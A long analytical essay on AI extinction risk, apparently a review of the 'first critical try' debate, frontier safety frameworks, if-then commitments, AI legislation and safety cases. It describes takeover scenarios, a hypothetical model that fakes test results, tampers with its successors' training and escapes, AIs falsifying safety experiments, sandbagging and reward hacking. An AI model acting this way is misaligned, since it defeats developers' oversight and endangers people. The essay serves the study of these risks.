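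Another commenter asked whether calling AI a one-shot problem adds anything to saying that extinction is irreversible. A reply gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If there is time to send several missions to deflect it, people face a deadline but can learn from a failed mission before the next one. If the only defence is a shield close to Earth, nobody finds out whether it works until the asteroid arrives. Launching a superintelligence is more like relying on the shield, because a failed attempt can make another attempt impossible.

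For Carlsmith, the first critical try comes when AI systems first have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that they could disempower humanity if they tried. From then on, people's safety depends on what the systems choose to do, because limits on what the systems can do no longer protect people. He describes four forms of this advantage and is more hopeful about avoiding some than others.

In the unilateral form, a single AI could take over without help from any other. Carlsmith counts copies as one AI if they work towards the same goals. He thinks people may be able to prevent such a takeover by keeping power widely distributed and defences strong, so that no system outmatches the rest of the world. Prevention would be difficult if one system started far ahead or improved itself very quickly.

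In the coordination form, no single AI could take over, but a group of them could together, and they would be able to coordinate. Carlsmith considers this harder to avoid, because the best defence against a superintelligent hacker may be another superintelligent system. The more people use AIs to restrain each other, the more power the AIs hold between them. Boaz Barak hopes that aligned systems could contain unaligned ones, but this would fail if the systems meant to do the containing sided with the others. People could rely more on ordinary software and other verifiable tools, or cut off the channels through which AIs might coordinate. Carlsmith thinks this could work against systems that are only somewhat superhuman. However, the message board that OpenAI's models shared unnoticed suggests that even today's channels are hard to police.

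AIs might also overwhelm people without coordinating, if enough of them sought power within a short time. Carlsmith calls this a short-term correlation advantage. A war or natural disaster could give many systems the same opportunity at once, or one system's attempt could encourage others to join in. Cutting off communication between AIs wouldn't prevent this, so he expects it to be even harder to avoid than coordination.

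The long-term form of correlation is similar to the short-term form but spreads the attempts over a longer period. It is easier to avoid because people have more time to respond. If two AIs escape six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second gets out, whereas they would have to deal with both at once if the escapes were only days apart.

People may not notice when the first critical try happens. The probability that a takeover attempt would succeed may rise a little with each new system, with no clear point at which it becomes dangerous. People could also lose control before any AI could seize it, if competition favoured organisations that left humans out of their decisions.

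### Learning something and learning enough

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano argued that Yudkowsky often treated the need to succeed on the first critical try as if it meant people could learn nothing beforehand. Sam Marks, now a researcher at Anthropic, similarly complained that Yudkowsky's framing played down trial and error.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people could gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, and in 2026 he denied ever proposing to get everything right from pure theory. One commenter defended him with an analogy about two people who live off selling paintings. If one asks whether they will sell enough to pay this month's rent, saying that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer the question.

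Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concluded in the same discussion that people disagree about how much of what they learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. He thought Yudkowsky's post did nothing to settle that. This seems right. The post shows that careful practice can fail to teach enough, but how much carries over from one probe to the next is weak evidence of how much carries over between AI models.

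Marks restated his view there that each level of capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker AIs can reduce that chance substantially. This work includes studying alignment on those systems, strengthening the world's defences and having the systems do alignment research. Its value depends on how much time people have, how well they use it and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks thinks Yudkowsky often points out how such preparation can fail but seldom engages with the best reasons for expecting it to help.

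Having AIs do the safety research is central to many people's hopes. Greenblatt notes that this makes it unclear which try is the critical one. It could be the handover of safety work as a whole, the first moment when the AIs could take over if they all conspired, or the superintelligence they eventually build. Wagner, who is more hopeful about this plan, wrote that critics might object that AI may speed up capability research more than alignment research, that a good solution may require a system that is already well aligned and extremely intelligent, or that AIs might become able to take over before they produced useful results. Wagner could find no thorough public reply to the plan from MIRI.

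The pseudonymous writer lc reviewed Yudkowsky's 2022 list in *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*. lc argues that developers only need to handle the change from one model to the next, and can improve their methods each time. The methods that worked on GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4. Yudkowsky may be right that the methods will eventually break, but he doesn't say at what level of capability, and that level determines how much alignment research people can get out of AI first.

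In lc's judgement, Christiano's 2022 predictions have also held up better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano foresaw that developers would train models on many short tasks, and that the first big scientific gains would come from people working closely with AI. A commenter thought the gap between the two was smaller than lc suggested, and recalled that Christiano had lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

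One reply to lc explains how small increases in capability could still end badly. In its example, a company's safety methods seem to work on GPT-5.5 and probably work on GPT-6. GPT-6.2 is only slightly more capable, but that is enough for it to fake its test results until the company uses it internally. It then tampers with the training of its successors and escapes. The danger stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though capability rises steadily.

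Byrnes makes the same point with an analogy to nuclear weapons. If you fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, it doesn't help to test one a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, and so on. Small steps reduce the risk only if something measurable changes before you reach the dangerous level, and if people know what to measure. Researchers can test how well safety lessons carry over between existing models, but they can't safely include a model that is able to take over in those tests.

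### When training hides the problem

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, examines how learning from failure can break down. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. If this works for AI alignment, he thinks, people will probably survive. He concludes that most of the danger lies in worlds where it doesn't work, and that researchers should concentrate on those.

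A sudden jump in capability or an AI that deliberately deceived its developers could break the cycle. Wentworth argues that it can also break without either, because training can hide problems. When people rate a model's answers and training rewards high ratings, a fault that the raters miss doesn't reduce the model's reward. If a fault is easier to disguise than to remove, training will favour the disguise, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. OpenAI reported an early case in 2017. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

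Suppose a coding model makes 100 serious errors in a month's work, and reviewers notice 80 of them. The developer trains the model on the reviews. Half of the noticed errors disappear, and the other half return in a form the reviewers can't spot. Sixty errors remain, but the reviewers now find none, so the developer has good reason to give the model more important work.

Raters can also miss a danger because they never think to ask about it. In an example Wentworth has used, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and gets a design that works, but nobody asks whether the generator would be easy to turn into a bomb.

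Yudkowsky has a related worry about tools that detect misaligned thoughts inside a model. Training a model to satisfy such a tool partly makes its thoughts more aligned and partly makes the misaligned ones harder to detect. Sam Bowman concedes that his plan of repeated audits has a milder version of this weakness. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some checks out of training, but only if they resist adjusting the model until it passes those too. Wentworth's argument doesn't settle how often training hides faults instead of removing them, which is an empirical question.

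### The arithmetic of repeated tries

A good chance of surviving one critical try may not be enough, because there may be many. Kokotajlo expects several in quick succession, as each generation of AI helps to build the next. If the tries are independent and the i-th has a probability p_i of ending in catastrophe, the chance of surviving all n of them is

survival = (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

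Kokotajlo's example uses a one-in-three risk per try. One try leaves a 67% chance of survival, and two leave about 44%. Much smaller risks also add up. With a 1% risk in each of 50 tries, the chance of surviving them all is about 60%. To raise it to 95%, developers would have to cut the risk per try to about 0.1%. How much brittleness people can tolerate in one system therefore depends on how many more such systems will follow.

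If the tries never end and each carries the same risk, catastrophe is eventually certain. For people to have a lasting chance of survival, the risk must shrink fast enough that the sum of all the risks stays finite. A risk proportional to 1/n on the nth try doesn't shrink fast enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the risk is 1/2 on the first try, 1/3 on the second, and so on, the chance of surviving 99 tries is 1%. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and the chance of survival never drops below 50%.

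This result describes an endless future and can mislead about any period that people could plan for. If the risk is 1% on the first try and 1/n of that on the nth, the chance of surviving a million tries is still about 87%, and it would take around 10^30 tries to bring it down to 50%. For planning, the size of the early risks and the number of tries matter much more than the limit.

Marks and Kokotajlo both expect a finite number of tries, ending either in catastrophe or when AIs can keep their successors aligned without human help. Yudkowsky also thinks a sufficiently capable superintelligence could easily align the next one. Another commenter was less sure, because AIs may keep redesigning themselves long after people stop contributing, and every generation would have to pass on its values without a serious mistake.

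The tries may not be independent either. Suppose developers use one method throughout, and there is a 1% chance that it has a fatal flaw that would cause failure at the first critical try. If they survive that try, the method is sound and the later tries add no risk, so the chance of surviving all 50 is 99%. Real systems would fall somewhere between this and full independence, because a success is evidence that the next system is safe only to the extent that the two systems are alike.

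Kokotajlo thinks people would have about a two-in-three chance of success if they had to get only one critical try right and were no more overoptimistic than usual. He puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies continue with their current plans, because there would be more than one critical try, companies understand their models poorly, they work in secrecy and, above all, they are competing. In several wargames at the AI Futures Project, the AIs warned their chief executives that they, the AIs, couldn't reliably align the next generation. The executives told them to carry on because rivals would otherwise get ahead. The estimates are Kokotajlo's judgement, and the wargames show only how players behaved in a fictional race.

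### What people who accept the argument want done

*Contra Collier on IABIED* summarizes the book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an immediate and verifiable worldwide halt to large-scale AI development. International treaties would bring computing hardware together under monitoring and stop research that could lead to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares regard other policies as basically irrelevant because they expect any developer using current or foreseeable methods, however careful, to cause human extinction.

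In 2022, Yudkowsky was less hopeful about a halt. He wrote that if the leading developers held back, they would only buy time, since better chips and algorithms would let weaker groups build dangerous systems later. He thought someone would have to use an aligned AI for a "pivotal act", a single action that would stop everyone else from building an unaligned one. His deliberately extreme example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. lc thinks Yudkowsky overstated the difficulty of a halt, because training the most advanced models has become far more expensive, and producing and deploying them takes the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people. In lc's view, governments could stop this work for more than two years if they were serious.

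A halt needs political support, and one commenter on lc's review doubted that the case for it was strong enough yet. Many leading researchers agree that the risk is real, but fewer agree that an indefinite worldwide halt is better than trying as hard as possible to solve alignment. A treaty is less likely without broader support from researchers. Another critic argued that a ban is also a one-shot problem, because it could fail irreversibly.

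Others accept much of the argument but want a less sweeping response. Kokotajlo hopes for international rules that would change the conditions of each attempt. If an AI had already been tested in realistic, very similar situations, and couldn't tell the tests from reality, the dangerous attempt would no longer really be the first. Layers of monitoring and backup would make failure less likely to be final. Another commenter suggested pausing at roughly human-level AI, when a serious failure might resemble a new criminal organisation or a very clever computer virus, which people could survive and learn from. But every major country would have to be willing and able to stop, and someone would have to judge correctly how close the dangerous level was.

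None of these proposals requires people to give up today's brittle chatbots. Like Barak, the proposals' supporters can tolerate frequent failures in those systems because people can still fix them.

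## The case for raising demands at capability thresholds

Nobody knows when AI systems will become capable enough for one failure to be irreversible. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested a way to prepare without agreeing on a date. Developers would promise that if an AI system can do X, they will have protections Y in place. If they don't, they must delay deploying the system, or stop developing it, until they do.

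Suppose a model complies with one in every hundred determined attempts to get help making a chemical weapon. If the model can provide no more help than a textbook, those failures do almost no harm. Once it can guide a beginner through the whole process, the same failure rate could lead to thousands of deaths. The threshold marks the level of capability at which the harm per failure is likely to jump, so the developer can reduce the failure rate or restrict access before the model reaches it.

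A developer's promise to add protections once a model reaches a dangerous capability can appeal to people with very different forecasts. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away gives up little by agreeing to expensive protections, and someone who expects it next year gets a written commitment to them. The developer also sets the conditions before it has a costly new model to sell. But the promise is worth little if the developer can't tell when a model has reached the threshold, or rewrites the conditions when it has to meet them.

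### What three developers require

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published frontier safety frameworks with thresholds for misalignment, for AI that does AI research, or for both. The two overlap because a misaligned model that works on its successors may be able to change them.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The table uses the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025.

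| Threshold | Evidence or safeguards required | If they are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | A strong argument that AI systems won't commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe | No automatic halt; Anthropic publishes its assessment of the risk |
| Anthropic: automated R&D | Strong arguments that users, thieves, insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
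| Google: stealth and situational awareness | Periodic assessments of the remaining misalignment risk, including from internal use | No external or high-risk internal deployment until Google judges the risk acceptable; development may continue |
| Google: accelerated or automated AI research | The same kind of assessment, plus a safety case and stronger security | The same limits on deployment; development may continue if security is adequate |
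| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, "High" | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard | OpenAI holds back deployment |
| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, "Critical" | Safeguards during development as well as deployment | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

A model reaches Google's lowest misalignment threshold when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google may then add protections when it uses the model internally, such as monitoring its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The higher thresholds apply when AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, or when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, for roughly what the team costs.

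Google requires deployment safeguards before a model goes to the public or into high-risk internal use, but not before further development. This could leave some tests without those safeguards. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began in a test, and Google's rule would have covered a similar case only if Google counted the test as high-risk internal use.

On paper, OpenAI's Critical threshold has the strictest consequence. A model reaches it by fully automating AI research, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. However, OpenAI sets no threshold for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) or undermining safeguards, which it treats as research categories. Its thresholds do seem to influence its decisions. When OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026,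 eWeek reported that the company's models were reaching the Critical level for cyber capability.

### When limited ability is enough

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings depends on both how people use a system and what it can do. People must rely on the system heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and the system must have a moderate ability to pursue goals by itself and conceal what it is doing. It reaches the threshold when it could plausibly carry out sabotage that would irreversibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely.

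Anthropic expects the problem to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety.

While the risk is only just plausible, a developer may be able to rely on a simple safety argument, based mostly on what the system can't do. A model that loses track of its plans after an hour can't keep up a deception for months, whatever its aims. This argument can hold even if the model's alignment is very brittle, because it doesn't depend on the model having the right aims.

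The argument from limited ability gets weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic then expects developers to combine several kinds of evidence. They would limit what models can access, review code, monitor how staff use the models, and look for evidence that the models aren't inclined to deceive or sabotage. They could still argue from limited ability, but only that the models can't carry out irreversible sabotage. Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally mean sabotage that goes unnoticed, presumably because developers can undo most of the sabotage they find.

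Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) indicates how complicated the argument has become. Anthropic still claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but that is now one of eight claims. Others concern misalignment the company knows about, misalignment it may have missed, and the chance that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe in either case.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the models have a severe, hidden misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It supports this view with four judgements, each more modest, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment.

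Several weak arguments can make a strong one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the four arguments has a 30% chance of missing a severe misalignment. If their failures are independent, all four will miss it less than 1% of the time. If they all depend on the model behaving in tests as it does elsewhere, one deceptive model could defeat all of them, and the chance could be close to 30%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may have more evaluation awareness (recognition that they may be under test) than it believes. It also warns that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

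In August, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

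Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own standard for this threshold but won't guarantee it, because AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests.

### When AI does the research

Anthropic's automated R&D threshold covers AI that can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams. For now, the company applies it only to AI research. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (defined as within a factor of five).

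The threshold is also met if AI progress accelerates dramatically. This requires Anthropic to observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. It must also seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues.

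Doubled progress means that one year brings as much progress as two years normally would. Improvements in AI multiply, so doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally triples its computing power and triples the efficiency of its algorithms each year. Its "effective" scale then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer progressing at the doubled rate gains a factor of 81 in a single year. For any speed-up r, the formula in this example is

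yearly gain = 9^r

If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient to make up the rest. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing independently, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to triple the speed of algorithmic progress. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra's simple model treats computing power and labour as equally important. The speed of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of the speed at which researchers work, so tripling it would require them to work nine times as fast. Cotra's estimate is slightly higher because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. It is very uncertain, but close to the twelvefold speed-up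 that Anthropic's staff informally report.

Under the same assumptions, doubling researchers' speed would speed up overall progress by only about 20%. This is why Anthropic distinguishes doubling progress from doubling researchers' productivity.

Anthropic refined the threshold again in July 2026 to cover a case in which AI speeds research up while something else slows it down. The pace of progress might then stay level, even though it would be far slower without AI. Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold, because the level trend might continue. The threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI), and Anthropic concedes that it has been difficult to put into practice.

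Faster progress also leaves less time for safety checks. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In its example, the effective scale of its models would normally triple in six months. If the rate of progress doubled, scale would grow ninefold in that time, and Anthropic would need a report every three months to keep growth between reports to a factor of three. Google sets alert thresholds below its more serious capability levels so that a model doesn't pass one of those levels between assessments. It says it may test more often, or move the alerts, if progress becomes too fast for the existing margin.

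Beyond this threshold, Anthropic wants developers to show that even users backed by a powerful state couldn't cause a catastrophe much more easily by using or stealing a model. The same should hold for employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Developers should also show that the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which may be the hardest part. By then, AI systems may do much of the research behind the risk assessment and be good at deceiving people and obscuring evidence. Anthropic therefore recommends very high standards of evidence and careful checks for whether AI systems have manipulated any of it.

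Checking for manipulation could take a lot of human work. Suppose AI systems run 1,000 safety experiments and falsify the results of ten. If staff repeat 50 experiments chosen at random, they have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the falsified ones. They would have to repeat around 300 to raise that chance to 97%. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, which would check more of the work but also relies on AI. The August Risk Report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well find mistakes that people missed, but its approval is weak evidence when the assessment covers its own honesty.

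### How the earlier thresholds held up

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this into a checkpoint that would lead only to more testing and faster preparation, because it had decided that the ability, at the level it originally had in mind, didn't call for those safeguards. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance and instead required an argument that each model was far enough from the thresholds. There were good reasons for this change, since fixed tests might miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, but it left more to the company's judgement.

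Anthropic (2026) also acknowledged lapses in the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests did not use basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk.

The best evidence for thresholds comes from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, though it hadn't established this. As a precaution, it applied the safeguards it had planned for a model with that ability, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen conversations for dangerous material, and better protection against theft of the model.

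Acting before the evidence is conclusive makes sense when the harm would be much larger than the cost of safeguards. Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million, and releasing a dangerous model without them would do $20 billion of harm on average. If they would prevent all of that harm, they are worth buying whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds one in 400.

The episode also showed some weaknesses. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little risk. According to the same blog post on the August Risk Report, Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguard classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier, and raised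 its past rating of chemical and biological risk as a result.

AI research ability was harder to judge. Under Anthropic's rules in force until February 2026, a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research would cross a threshold called AI R&D-4, and the company would have to write an affirmative case. This document would identify the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them.

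On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was sensible, because readers could examine the argument for safety even if they doubted that the model was below the threshold.

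Anthropic's February 2026 risk report claimed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* later found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this claim, though the risk may still have been very low.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Two weeks after that statement, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the policy. In the old policy, it had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strong arguments for safety are among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following by itself.

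The reason it gives is a collective-action problem, in which the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this situation hadn't yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

The argument depends on how much a pause would change what competitors do. Suppose a careful developer's models add one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe and a careless rival's add four. If the careful developer stops, its one point disappears, so total risk rises only if the rival's share grows by more than one point as a result, perhaps because the rival loses a source of safety techniques or a reason to be careful. That could happen, but Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of the effect. Any developer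 that considers itself more careful than the others can also use this argument, so it could justify all of them in continuing.

Anthropic still makes some conditional promises to delay. If it has, or will soon have, a model beyond the automated R&D threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. It says it may also pause in other circumstances, but it does not promise to delay in the situation that prompted the rewrite, where competitors are close behind and careless.

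GovAI, an AI governance research group, confirms in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy presented some of these industry-wide recommendations as Anthropic's own commitments. GovAI also points out that some promises still apply whatever competitors do, such as keeping at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach the chemical and biological weapons thresholds.

Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thought Anthropic had broken important promises that people had relied on, and that this made later trust and coordination harder, both between companies and with governments. He was glad Anthropic had admitted in advance that it wouldn't keep the promises, but didn't think this excused it from the consequences. In a second post, he identified flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle.

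Mowshowitz's objection is serious for if-then commitments in general. Others can plan around a promise only if they expect the developer to keep it when the condition comes true. Anthropic changed its promise just as it was finding the condition harder to rule out. The timing gives outsiders a reason to discount similar promises, though it doesn't prove that this difficulty motivated the change.

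Other developers have also kept some flexibility in their commitments. Google says some of its recommended protections will do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them. When assessing misuse risk, it can consider whether an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already available. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, say so publicly and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall danger.

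### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's research threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

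With Anthropic's example figures, a speed-up of 1.97 gives a yearly gain of about 76, compared with 81 for a full doubling. No available measurement is precise enough to tell the two apart.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day. According to AP (2026), it found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and gave a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up. In Anthropic's example, that range corresponds to yearly gains of 17 to 729. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

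Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about the risk. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not have resolved the question.

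Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it described the threshold in its filings to investors. On 2 November it said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The next day it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The last two statements are compatible, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where Anthropic's research is heading.

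Zinner defends the use of forecasts because, by the time test results show that progress has sped up, the research behind the new models is already over. Anthropic has admitted that in the past it noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But forecasts are harder to check than results, and Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. Forecasts can also be too high or too low. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

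Crossing the threshold brought Anthropic's own plans into effect, though it didn't oblige the company to stop. Those plans include ambitious security research, the comprehensive logs, systematic tests of Claude's alignment, and risk reports with outside review. Anthropic had already completed a related goal. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October, using an automated system it had built, the company met its goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined.

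Anthropic told investors it was considering revising the policy again to ensure that people stay in control of frontier development, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. The company doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible.

### Scores and laws

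Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025). They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, covering risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted every best practice already found in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

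Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, set capability thresholds for pausing development, or searched systematically for unknown risks. The scores predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google's frameworks and measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Still, a company that hasn't said how much risk it will accept can't easily show that a safeguard has reduced the risk enough.

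Laws can make a framework harder to ignore. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

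New York's RAISE Act is similar, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Neither law sets the thresholds. A developer in Anthropic's position could still weaken its promises, as long as it published and explained the change.

The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess risks including loss of control. They must define levels of risk in advance, decide which are acceptable, and not go ahead if the risk is too high. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act gave the European Commission the power to enforce those duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever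 is higher. Companies still propose their own criteria for acceptable risk, though the Commission can challenge them.

Anthropic would go further than this. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all the relevant frontier developers, deciding which companies have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

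## What a strong guarantee could consist of

Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries have for decades written safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) explains how AI developers could do the same.

Under Clymer and colleagues' definition, the developer has to show that the chance of a catastrophe, in a stated setting and over a stated period, is below an agreed limit such as 0.1%. The developer first lists specific outcomes to rule out, such as a copy of the model leaving the company's servers. It then argues that the parts of the system won't cause any of these outcomes, either alone or together. The argument has to cover both cases because a company may run millions of copies of a model. Clymer and colleagues would set lower limits for worse outcomes, and regulators would withdraw approval if new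 evidence undermined the case.

### Four ways to argue that a system is safe

The easiest argument to check is that the system can't do the harm, even with no restrictions on it. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists ways the system or its users could cause a catastrophe. It then designs simpler tasks that the system would have to manage before it could do any of these things. Developers train the system on the simpler tasks, and if it still fails, it presumably can't do the harder ones either. The weak point is the red team's list, because users may think of something the team missed or make the system more capable by connecting it to other software.

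Once a model could do the harm if left unrestricted, the developer can argue that monitoring and limits on its access will stop it.

For a model that could get past those limits, the developer has to argue that it won't try. Brittleness matters most here, because good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways to address this. A developer could argue that the model would cause a catastrophe only if it were deliberately waiting for a good opportunity, and then show that it isn't. Or the developer could examine the model's internal workings to find out whether it represents its actions as harmless. They thought both would probably require fundamental research advances.

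The last argument is that credible AI advisers vouch for the system. The advisers have to be at least as reliable as human decision-makers, and the developer has to argue separately that the advisers are trustworthy.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in roughly this order as systems become more capable. The evidence therefore gets harder to collect as the stakes rise, because developers can see a model fail at a task but can't directly observe that it lacks a motive. The paper rates sixteen example arguments on whether developers could make them soon, how much confidence they could give and whether they would still work for very powerful systems, and none gets the top rating on all three.

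Developers can make the first kind of argument today for weaker models and for harms that need abilities the model clearly lacks. For the most capable models, it is now only part of the case for safety, as Anthropic's August Risk Report illustrates. Nobody has yet made a conclusive argument that a highly capable model is trustworthy.

### A safety case for a research agent

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. An argument explains why the evidence, such as a test result, supports the claim.

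Suppose a developer wants an AI agent to write training code for its next model over the next three months. One outcome to rule out is that the agent plants a hidden flaw that makes the next model misaligned. Part of the safety case might look like this (the example and its figures are invented):

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
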